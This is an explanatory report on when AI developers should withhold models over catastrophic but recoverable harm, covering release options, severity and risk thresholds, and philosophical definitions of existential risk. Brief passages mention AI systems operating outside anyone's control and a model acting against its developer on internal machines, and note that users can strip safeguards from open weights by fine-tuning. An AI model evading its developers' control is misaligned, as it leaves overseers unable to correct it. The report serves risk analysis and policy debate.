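# Withholding AI Models over Catastrophic but Non-Existential Harm, and Setting the Severity Threshold

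## What it means to withhold a model, and how risk is described

Withholding an AI model means not making it generally available. The developer may delay or cancel the release, restrict access, or keep the model for its own staff. Most large models go on general sale, and some are free to download, but developers sometimes withhold a finished model because their own staff or a government thinks people could use it to do great harm.

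Suppose a developer's tests suggest that a new model could help someone with modest training in biology carry out an attack that kills several thousand people. Nothing in the tests points to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Nearly all of the model's users would want it for ordinary work, some of it medical. Should the developer release it? How large and how likely does a harm have to be to justify withholding a model?

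Four routes to very large harm come up often in this debate. The first is biological and chemical weapons, where a model could supply knowledge and laboratory guidance that a would-be attacker lacks. The second is cyberattacks, where a model could find flaws in the software that runs hospitals, banks or power grids and write the code to exploit them. The third is loss of control, where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The fourth is large-scale manipulation, where someone uses a model to change what many people believe or do without their full awareness, for example before an election.

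Developers agree more about some of these risks than others. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, described an emerging consensus on weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour. But when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's listed manipulation as a threat.

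### From published weights to no further training

The choice is rarely between everyone and no one. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and Seger and colleagues, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), called the contrast between open and closed release a false dichotomy. For a model that might be dangerous, these are the options that matter, from the widest access to the narrowest:

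1. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and alter it.
2. The developer keeps the weights and offers general access through its own service, such as a chatbot, with few limits on what people may ask of it.
3. The service stays open to all but has safeguards. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, filters check what goes in and comes out, and staff look for misuse and close accounts.
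4. Only vetted users get access, after the developer has checked who they are and what they want the model for.
5. Only the developer's own staff use the model.
6. The developer stops training the model any further.

Limiting a model to vetted users, keeping it for internal use and halting its training all count as withholding it. A company that keeps a model's weights private but sells access to anyone has not withheld the model in this sense, though people who favour open models might use the word differently.

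Publishing the weights is the only step on this list that a developer cannot reverse. A company that runs a model on its own computers can shut off access at once. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, after the US government put export controls on two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, and it restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. A developer can also restore access in stages. Mythos 5 went back first to a select group of government-approved organisations, according to Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

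A developer can still close a service, but this stops only future use. Users keep what they have already learned from the model, and a competitor may by then have trained its own model to imitate the answers.

A developer cannot shut off a model after publishing its weights, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, counts this as a significant barrier for casual users. But anyone who has stored a copy can still run it or post it somewhere else. The developer also cannot ensure that flaws it discovers later are fixed, because nobody has to install the fix. People who hold the weights can also remove the safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning the model (training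 it a little further on examples they choose) until it stops refusing.

Some protection survives publication. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes careful filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Developers can also test the worst case by fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes. OpenAI reported that versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models fine-tuned in this way still fell short of its high capability thresholds. For an open release, such tests are more useful than tests of the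 unmodified model, because a determined attacker will modify it.

A developer can widen access later but cannot narrow it once the weights are out, so there is some value in starting with a small group and gradually admitting larger ones. This argument is weaker if the model is poorly secured while access is limited. Thieves who copied the weights of an internal model would turn it into an open-weight model, perhaps one without any safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known, publicly confirmed case of such a theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

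Restricting a model to internal use also does little to prevent loss of control, because a model that acts against its developer's wishes can do so on the developer's own machines. This is the main reason a halt to training is on the list. Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy, for example, requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For a model with "Critical" capability, it requires them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

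### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens, usually over a stated period such as a year. Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, measured in deaths, injuries, money or another stated measure. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm, which is the average yearly loss over a very long run of identical years.

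Suppose, with invented figures, that the earlier model might help with a biological attack that would kill 5,000 people, and that without safeguards the chance of someone carrying out such an attack with its help would be 1 in 1,000 a year. The expected harm is then 5,000 × 1/1,000, or five deaths a year. This is the inherent risk, the risk the model would pose without safeguards. If the developer adds refusals, filters and monitoring that stop nine attacks out of ten, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000 a year and the expected harm to half a death a year. This remaining risk is the residual risk. The severity is unchanged, because an attack that gets through would still kill 5,000 people.

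The example also shows why it is unwise to report expected harm alone. A factory machine that kills one worker every two years has the same expected harm, half a death a year. A regulator may well want to treat the machine and the model differently, but needs to see probability and severity separately to do so.

Some of the remaining attackers might have succeeded anyway, with a textbook or an older model. If half of them would have, the release adds only 1 in 20,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. This is the marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline. It depends on the model's uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's or group's ability to cause harm. A model that provides alarming information gives little uplift if the same information is easy to find with a search, or if the attacker's main difficulty is getting materials.

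Marginal risk is useful to know, but it depends heavily on the baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that developers compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with every release, small additions can accumulate unnoticed. Even if no single release looks alarming, twenty that each add 1 in 20,000 bring the yearly chance to roughly 1 in 1,000, the starting level for the model without any safeguards.

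### Severity, risk and capability thresholds

A developer or regulator who wants a rule, rather than a new argument for each model, has to set a threshold, and people set it in three quite different places.

A severity threshold is a size of harm above which special rules for release apply. The United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a comparison, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of economic damage. AI developers have no common figure. A severity threshold alone cannot settle whether to release a model, because it leaves out probability, and almost any capable model could conceivably contribute to a thousand deaths.

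A risk threshold limits severity and likelihood together. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they suggest a rule that caps, in percentage points, any increase in the likelihood that cybercriminals will use a system to cause a given amount of damage.

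A capability threshold is a level of model ability that is used as a proxy for risk and triggers safeguards or a halt. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025, one such threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It does not specify a number of deaths or a probability.

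The hypothetical model from the example gets a different result under each kind of threshold. In this illustration, the risk threshold allows at most a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

| Threshold | Service without safeguards | Service with safeguards | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity: more than 1,000 deaths | Above the line (5,000) | Above the line (5,000) | Above the line (5,000) |
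| Risk: at most 1 in 5,000 a year | Above the line (1 in 1,000) | Below the line (1 in 10,000) | Probably above the line, since users can remove the safeguards |
| Capability: significant help to a novice | Above the line | Above the line | Above the line |

A developer has to choose among three forms of release, and only the risk threshold distinguishes between them, so in principle it is the threshold to use. Koessler and colleagues agree, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because a laboratory can test what a model is able to do far more reliably than anyone can estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe. However, capability is only a proxy for risk. The same capability poses more risk when there are many willing attackers and poor defences than when there are few attackers and good defences, and testing the model does not show which is the case.

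They propose using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. A company first chooses the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability of the AI system to actual deaths or damage, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would cross the risk threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. Suppose the estimated yearly chance of an attack stays at 1 in 50,000 with an AI system that can only explain textbook biology, but rises to 1 in 1,000 with one that can guide a novice past their mistakes. If the risk threshold is 1 in 5,000, the capability threshold belongs somewhere between those two abilities. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that, in practice, companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could possibly lead to disaster and not how likely that was. Ziosi and colleagues made much the same complaint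 in 2026.

The terms can be confusing. OpenAI's first safety policy, from 2023, called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them by what a model could do. Most companies' policies use two thresholds in sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum describes. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must judge whether the residual risk, with safeguards in place, is acceptable, but it does not automatically have to withhold the model. This second judgement is effectively a risk threshold, though it usually has no figure attached. OpenAI's test, for example, is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold.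 Evaluators would probably struggle to do that with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize" unless someone had first specified which harms count and what probability of them is too high.

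## Where existential harm ends and catastrophic harm begins

Long before the debate over withholding language models, philosophers distinguished disasters that humanity can recover from and those it cannot. Most of the definitions in use go back to Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks on a grid by scope, meaning how many people a harm would reach, and intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. Scope and intensity together make up severity. Bostrom left probability out of the grid, as a third dimension that could be added.

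| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm destroys its victims or cripples them irreversibly. An existential risk is both global and terminal. The bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

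Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover from either. The same Reich could be terminal for the peoples it persecuted, so one event can belong in two cells of the grid, depending on whose survival is in question.

In 2013, Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". The word "premature" matters because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does. The word "desirable" makes the definition depend explicitly on a judgement about what kind of future is worth having.

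In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Ord (2020) defined existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He distinguished three ways of losing that potential: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form that nobody can change. He excluded "new dark ages", however bad, if they would end. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* points out that Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude animals or whatever might succeed our species.

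None of these definitions includes a number of deaths. For numbers, people usually turn to Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), who were defining a wider class of disaster in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They wrote that 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage would be too small to count as a global catastrophe, and that 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage would be large enough. They deliberately left the range in between vague and saw no need yet for a precise cut-off. Later readers have tended to treat the upper mark as the threshold. Baum (2009), for example, reviewed the book and gave its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion "or more", leaving out the vague range.

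For Bostrom and Cirkovic, existential risks are an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. This report uses "catastrophic harm" more narrowly, only for harm that humanity can recover from, and sets a much lower threshold for it. The earlier example of an attack that kills 5,000 people would fall below even the smaller of their two figures, but it would count as catastrophic under the United Kingdom's risk register. The figures in company policies and statutes are mostly closer to the register's than to Bostrom and Cirkovic's.

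### Permanence and the number of dead

Existential harm differs from catastrophic harm in that the loss is permanent. The death toll is often a clue to permanence, but a poor one. Humanity could recover from a conventional world war that killed a hundred million people, while a regime that killed hardly anyone could cause existential harm if it oppressed the whole world permanently.

"Permanent" needs a careful definition, though. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) imagined a totalitarian government that takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out, and a 1% chance of being overthrown. If losing our potential means that a good future has become impossible, then this takeover has not destroyed our potential, because a good future is still possible, though very unlikely. Greaves considered that conclusion wrong, and so would most people.

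Greaves therefore preferred to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average of how good the future could turn out to be, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In simplified form, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The left side is the expected loss from the event. The bracket on the right is the expected loss from extinction, which serves as the yardstick. Greaves suggested 90% for α but thought that 50% would also be reasonable.

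In an invented example, the future has an expected value of 100 today and 0 after extinction, and life under the dictatorship or after a permanent collapse is worth close to nothing. The dictatorship, with its 1% chance of escape, leaves an expected value of about 1. That loss of about 99 is an existential catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%. A collapse with a 95% chance of full recovery reduces expected value by about 5, well short of either threshold. A collapse with a 30% chance of recovery reduces it by about 70, which is enough if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. People who agree on all the facts about that collapse could therefore disagree about whether it is existential.

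The benchmark depends on a moral view. Greaves pointed out that some people do not think early extinction would be enormously bad, for example because they give little weight to people who would never be born if it happened. They would need a different benchmark.

The formula can also count a harm as existential even if humanity recovers completely. Greaves imagined a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, after which things return to normal by 2200. With enough victims, the loss of expected value could match that from extinction. Requiring the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom and Ord do, excludes this case. Greaves saw a choice between a simple definition and one that concentrates on the cases people actually worry about, none of which resembles the sadist's.

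### Some hard cases

The world's population is a little over eight billion, so an engineered pandemic that killed 0.01% of people would kill about 800,000. That death toll is in the range Bostrom and Cirkovic left vague, though the economic damage alone might exceed $10 trillion and put the pandemic above that range. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord put the possible toll of Covid-19 at more than 25 million, about thirty times as large a share of humanity, and he was clear that Covid was not an existential risk.

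If 10% of the world's population died, the dead would number about 800 million. This would easily qualify as a global catastrophe, but under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions it would not be existential unless something permanent followed. The Black Death, a partial precedent, killed roughly a third of Europe's people without ending European civilisation.

A pandemic that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, and the death toll alone would not determine whether the harm was existential. The same pandemic could be the worst event in human history, if the survivors' descendants rebuilt, or what Bostrom called a "crunch" and Ord an unrecoverable collapse, if they never regained modern technology.

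Suppose next that a cyberattack cuts off electricity across several countries for months and tens of thousands of people die. Bostrom's grid would classify this as local and endurable. Bostrom and Cirkovic's test is harder to apply, because they required damage on a global scale but interpreted that loosely. Their list of past global catastrophes includes the Taiping Rebellion and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, both in China. So a blackout that killed 10 million people in one region would presumably qualify, but one that killed 50,000 probably would not.

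A worldwide collapse followed by a slow recovery is where the philosophical definitions differ most from ordinary usage. Ord noted that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. A dark age of 1,000 years would take up at most one part in 100,000 of that time, although about forty generations would live and die in it. Bostrom allowed that such a collapse could still count as existential if a desirable future must include as many as possible of the people alive today, who might otherwise live to benefit from radically longer lives. In that case, even a delay of eighty years would be an existential disaster. He called this a deep problem about value and did not try to resolve it.

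A permanent worldwide dictatorship is existential under both Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, even if it kills few people, provided that life under it is bad enough. A permanent world government under which people flourished would not count. Under Bostrom's definition, a cruel global regime that fell after ten years would not count either, because it would be endurable.

| Case | Bostrom's grid | Existential for Ord? | Global catastrophe for Bostrom and Cirkovic? |
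|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills 0.01% | Global, endurable | No | Unclear on deaths; yes if damage reaches $10 trillion |
| Pandemic kills 10%, civilisation recovers | Global, endurable | No | Yes |
| Pandemic kills 99%, survivors rebuild | Global, endurable | No | Yes |
| Pandemic kills 99%, survivors never rebuild | Global, terminal | Yes, unrecoverable collapse | Yes |
| Regional power failure kills tens of thousands | Local, endurable | No | Probably not |
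| Worldwide collapse, recovery after 1,000 years | Global, endurable | No | Yes |
| Permanent world dictatorship kills few | Global, terminal | Yes, unrecoverable dystopia | Yes, because existential risks are a subset |

A severity threshold that counted only deaths would miss the dictatorship. It would also put the two 99% pandemics in the same class, but this second problem is harmless for most decisions about AI models, because a developer with good reason to expect either pandemic should obviously stop.

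### How a recoverable catastrophe can lead to an unrecoverable one

The table doesn't account for how a disaster that humanity survives could leave it less able to survive the next one. Ord calls something that raises existential risk in this indirect way a risk factor. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he explained that a risk factor can be measured by imagining a world without it and asking how much lower the total existential risk would be.

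Ord's main example was war between great powers. He guessed that removing all chance of such a war would remove about a tenth of this century's existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He put the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is one in sixty, or a little under two percentage points. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a best guess of between 0.05% and 2% for an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century. The two estimates measure different things, and both are personal judgements. The fortyfold range in the second suggests that very little is known about the risk.

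War is the simplest way for a harm made possible by an AI model to lead to something worse. If a biological attack killed several hundred thousand people and one government blamed another, the retaliation could do more damage than the attack. War could also make people more likely to lose control of AI. Ord has warned that developers who race each other to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, and governments at war or expecting war would have even stronger reasons to do so.

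A catastrophe can also weaken the institutions people would need in the next one. Covid is the best recent evidence on this. Before the pandemic, Ord expected a clear and present danger to unite people. By his later account, Covid did so for a few months, and then the response split along existing national and political lines. He also thought that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention performed worse than their reputations suggested.

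However, people can also learn from a disaster how to prevent the next one. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, although experts had expected them to take at least two. That speed should also help against an engineered disease. Ord had also expected a burst of spending on defence against future pandemics, but found the spending disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. On this evidence, a catastrophe can improve technical defences without making governments much more careful.

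Ord doubted that combinations of disasters add much to the total risk. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. A "double catastrophe" therefore adds much risk only if the first event makes the second much more likely and the second is already a serious risk. Ord put the risk that a natural pandemic destroys humanity's potential at about 1 in 10,000 a century. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme climate change, and it would multiply the pandemic risk by ten, that risk would rise only to about 1.45 in 10,000.

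If the risk were much larger, say a 1 in 20 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century (an invented figure), some other catastrophe that raised it by just a tenth would add 1 in 200, about a hundred times as much as in the pandemic example. If this reasoning is right, the most important question about a recoverable catastrophe is whether it would worsen the few largest dangers, even slightly. Ord acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of risk factors and the collapse of civilisation.

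Almost anything that weakens a society could count as a risk factor, and Ord worried that people would use the label to promote causes they already favoured. Someone who wants to stop the release of an AI model could use it in the same way, because they can nearly always describe a chain of events that leads from a moderate harm to the end of civilisation. The chain proves little unless they can say roughly how probable each step is.

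### Would humanity recover?

History gives some grounds for confidence. Bostrom and Cirkovic listed about a dozen past disasters that killed more than 10 million people, including two world wars and the 1918 influenza, and humanity survived them all. People also seem able to reinvent farming if they have to. Ord noted that it arose independently in several places, including the Middle East, east Asia, New Guinea and the Americas.

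Humanity's long survival also suggests that the natural risk of extinction is low. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of lasting this long would have been 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. Ord concluded that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 a century. But this is limited evidence of humanity's ability to recover. Humans may have survived because they are resilient or because huge asteroids rarely hit the Earth, and the record cannot fully separate the two. Bostrom also pointed out that the record is a biased sample, because only survivors can observe it.

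The more worrying arguments are about whether the survivors of a collapse could industrialize again. Bostrom suggested that a society trying to rebuild might find the easily reached coal, oil and minerals already gone. The industrial revolution also began only once, whereas farming may have had many origins. Greaves listed the industrial revolution among the past events that may have been unlikely beforehand yet necessary for what came after. If so, survivors might return to farming but never industrialize.

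However, Bostrom allowed that preserved knowledge could make recovery easier for the survivors. Robert Wiblin, one of Ord's interviewers, suggested that even a billion people might be too few to support the specialised work behind modern technology, such as making microprocessors. Ord replied that a billion people could at least regain the technology the world had when its population was about that size, and could probably go further because they would know which machines are possible. He agreed that some populations would be too small, since ten people could not do it. The 80 million survivors of the 99% pandemic are a difficult case between these two. By rough estimates, about that many people were alive three thousand years ago, long before anyone had an industrial economy.

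Ord's view of nuclear war is similar. He wrote that there was no known way for an all-out war with the arsenals of the time to cause extinction, and no "solid story" about how it could permanently end civilisation. But he expected the arsenals to grow. He also pointed out that scientists didn't think of nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, until the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first bombs. The lack of a known mechanism is some comfort, but less than if people had searched longer and harder for one.

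Recovery looks likely after a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or less, but the evidence becomes thin well before the death toll reaches 99%. A modern, connected world economy has never collapsed everywhere at once. After most past disasters, people in less affected regions could trade with the survivors, resettle their land and preserve their knowledge. Survivors of a future disaster might also have to live with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI, which survivors of the Black Death did not face.

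Nobody can reliably tell in advance which disasters humanity would recover from, and even afterwards it may take a long time to find out. Greaves noted that someone writing just after a worldwide takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. In one of Greaves's cases, only the regime's inner circle knows that its AI technology has made it impossible to overthrow, and everyone else still reasonably hopes for rescue.

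A developer has to treat the boundary between catastrophic and existential harm as a matter of probability. Suppose that releasing a model would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people. The expected harm is 8,000 deaths a year. If 1 such pandemic in 100 would lead to permanent collapse, the release also adds 1 in 10 million a year to existential risk. Someone more confident about recovery might put the chance of collapse at 1 in 10,000, which makes the added existential risk a hundred times smaller. These two people could agree completely about what the model can do, so no test of the model would settle their disagreement.

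## Why harm short of extinction can justify withholding

If the deaths that a release might cause are reason enough to withhold a model, a developer does not first have to settle how likely humanity is to recover from them. The argument for withholding over recoverable harm has five premises:

1. Releasing the model adds a real chance of mass harm.
2. Most of the people harmed would be third parties who never agreed to the risk.
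3. Withholding the model lowers that chance.
4. No milder measure, such as refusals, filters or monitoring, lowers it enough.
5. The benefits of releasing the model immediately do not outweigh the reduction in risk.

If all five premises are true, the developer should withhold the model, at least until one of them stops being true. The argument supports only as much withholding as the risk requires. If limiting the model to vetted users would lower the chance of harm enough, the argument does not justify the stronger measure of cancelling the release.

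Whether release adds risk, whether withholding reduces it and whether safeguards would be enough instead are mostly factual questions, and the answers differ from model to model. For example, withholding may achieve little if a rival releases a similar model a month later. The other two premises depend on moral judgements. The victims' lack of consent matters only if endangering bystanders is worse than endangering volunteers. Comparing benefits with risks requires weighing gains for a great many users, which may include lives saved, against a small chance of thousands of deaths.

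Some people would reject the argument without considering its premises, because they think existential risk matters far more than anything else.

### How much worse extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason for treating recoverable catastrophes as secondary. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

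If only deaths among the living count, most people are right. With today's population, the first war would kill about 8 billion people, and killing the remaining 1% would add about 80 million. But Parfit also counted the future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If this possible history were a single day, he wrote, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. He expected agreement from classical utilitarians, who would mourn the lost happiness, and from people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness but would mourn the lost achievements in science, art and moral progress. Both groups would have to assume that the surviving 1% could eventually rebuild, which is far from certain.

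Ranking outcomes by how bad they are does not make it acceptable to cause the less bad ones. A bomb that kills a thousand people is far worse than one that kills ten, but nobody concludes that the smaller bomb is acceptable.

Parfit also saw a moral objection to risking harm far short of extinction. In his essay *The Further Future*, he imagined a community that chooses a risky energy policy, which raises its standard of living somewhat for two centuries and then leads to a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. In *Reasons and Persons*, two pages before he compared the wars, he wrote that there "must be a moral objection" to this choice, though he admitted that he had not found the principle that would explain it. The case is unusually difficult because the choice of energy policy affects which people are later born. The victims would never have existed under the safer policy, so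 the risky one is not worse for them. A release decision is easier to judge, because nearly everyone whom a model might harm in the next few years is already alive and would be worse off than if the model had been withheld.

Bostrom turned a similar ranking into a rule for action he called maxipok. Under maxipok, anyone pursuing the impartial good should try to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. On a literal reading, a pandemic that kills 100 million people is OK if humanity recovers. A developer who followed only maxipok would have no reason to prevent that pandemic, except for its effect on existential risk.

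However, Bostrom meant the rule for people deciding how to do the most good, which is only one part of morality. A developer who releases a dangerous model needs a different kind of justification from a donor who funds asteroid defence instead of malaria nets, because the donor has failed to help some people while the developer has contributed to killing them. Bostrom also called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb, as a commenter defending it on the forum post *Against Maxipok* pointed out. The commenter thought it should be judged by how often it leads to good choices compared with other rules that people might adopt. Maxipok can't be used to choose between two options that carry the same existential risk. A developer is in roughly this position if a model could plausibly contribute to several thousand deaths but nothing worse.

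The post was a short version of *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), in which William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that maxipok can give bad answers even to people who care mainly about the long-term future. They split the effect of an action x into two parts:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

Pₓ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and Kₓ is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P_b and K_b are the same quantities if nobody acts. The first part is the gain from making existential catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better in other ways.

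In MacAskill and Assadi's example, a strong world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%, because it would be more authoritarian and less diverse. If the future without the government is worth 100 if humanity survives, removing the risk adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the permanent loss of value adds 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government makes things worse by 4, yet anyone who followed maxipok would choose it. MacAskill and Assadi concede that maxipok would work if nearly all possible futures were either superb or almost worthless, but they doubt this. If they are right, a recoverable catastrophe can matter to the long-term future without threatening extinction. For instance, a large biological attack might lead frightened governments to adopt surveillance that they never give up.

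Parfit's ranking does affect the decision when a release raises one kind of risk and lowers the other. Suppose a release adds ten expected deaths a year from recoverable attacks but lowers the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a billion, perhaps because it also helps people defend themselves. With 8 billion people alive, the lower extinction risk saves about eight expected lives a year. The release is slightly harmful if only the living count, but overwhelmingly good if everyone who might live in the next billion years counts too. But nobody can measure a change of 1 in a billion in the risk of extinction, so supporters of a release could claim that it lowers the risk by that much, and critics could claim that it raises it.

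### What prevention is worth to people alive now

The interests of people now alive are a firmer basis for the argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the loss of future generations, because many citizens do not share that concern and because treating the loss as overwhelmingly bad would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in existential risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis avoids such extremes because it is based largely on what citizens would willingly pay for their own safety. Shulman and Thornley think it still justifies spending far more on prevention than the United States does.

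The analysis relies on a figure called the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains it with the example of a group of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. This figure is not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

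Shulman and Thornley apply the figure to "global catastrophes", defined as events that kill at least 5 billion people, far more than in most cases that AI developers worry about. They list measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They estimate that these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such an event would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that is 181,500 expected lives saved. At $7 million each, the lowest official value they considered, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today, and that share alone exceeds the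 cost of the measures.

The 0.1-point figure is the argument's weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it only as a low minimum that the measures would plausibly meet, and they could hardly do more, because no event of this size has ever happened.

Their calculation for a smaller disaster is more useful for release decisions. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which makes the yearly chance roughly 1%, and preventive measures would have to remove only a fifth of it. This calculation doesn't depend on extinction risk or on forecasts of unprecedented events. By the same reasoning, a release that raised the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 points would do $32 billion of expected harm a year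 to Americans alone.

The most serious objection is that cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses without regard to who receives them. If that release saved its users $33 billion in time and trouble each year, it would pass the test, even though the people killed would gain nothing from it. The objection is stronger because US agencies base the official values mainly on studies of how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. The workers in those studies were paid for the risk and had at least some choice about it, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would have no payment and no choice.

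A defender could reply that the gains and losses even out over many decisions. The same person is at risk from one rule and benefits from the next, and nearly everyone ends up better off than if the government had used another method. This is plausible for road safety, where governments make thousands of small decisions, but less so for AI, where a handful of companies make a few very large ones.

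Officials also disagree about whether to put a price on health. In January 2026, the EPA stopped doing so in an air-pollution rule for gas turbines because it thought the dollar figures suggested more certainty than it had. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency would still estimate how much pollution its rules prevent. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* criticised the change as a break with decades of bipartisan consensus. The EPA is right that a single dollar figure can look more precise than it is. But regulators who refuse to name a price still have to decide whether cleaner air is worth the cost, and their decision implies one. Giving a wide range of values would address the EPA's concern about false certainty better than giving no value.

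### Risks that the victims never accepted

Many people would object to a dangerous release on the simpler ground that a company has no right to gamble with strangers' lives. On a rights-based view, people have a claim against being killed and also some claim against being put in serious danger. Nobody can cancel these claims just by gaining more than the victims lose. In an example from Parfit's essay, someone who leaves a man-trap on their land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old child ten years later, even though the child did not exist when they left it. Neither the delay nor the fact that they had no particular victim in mind excuses them.

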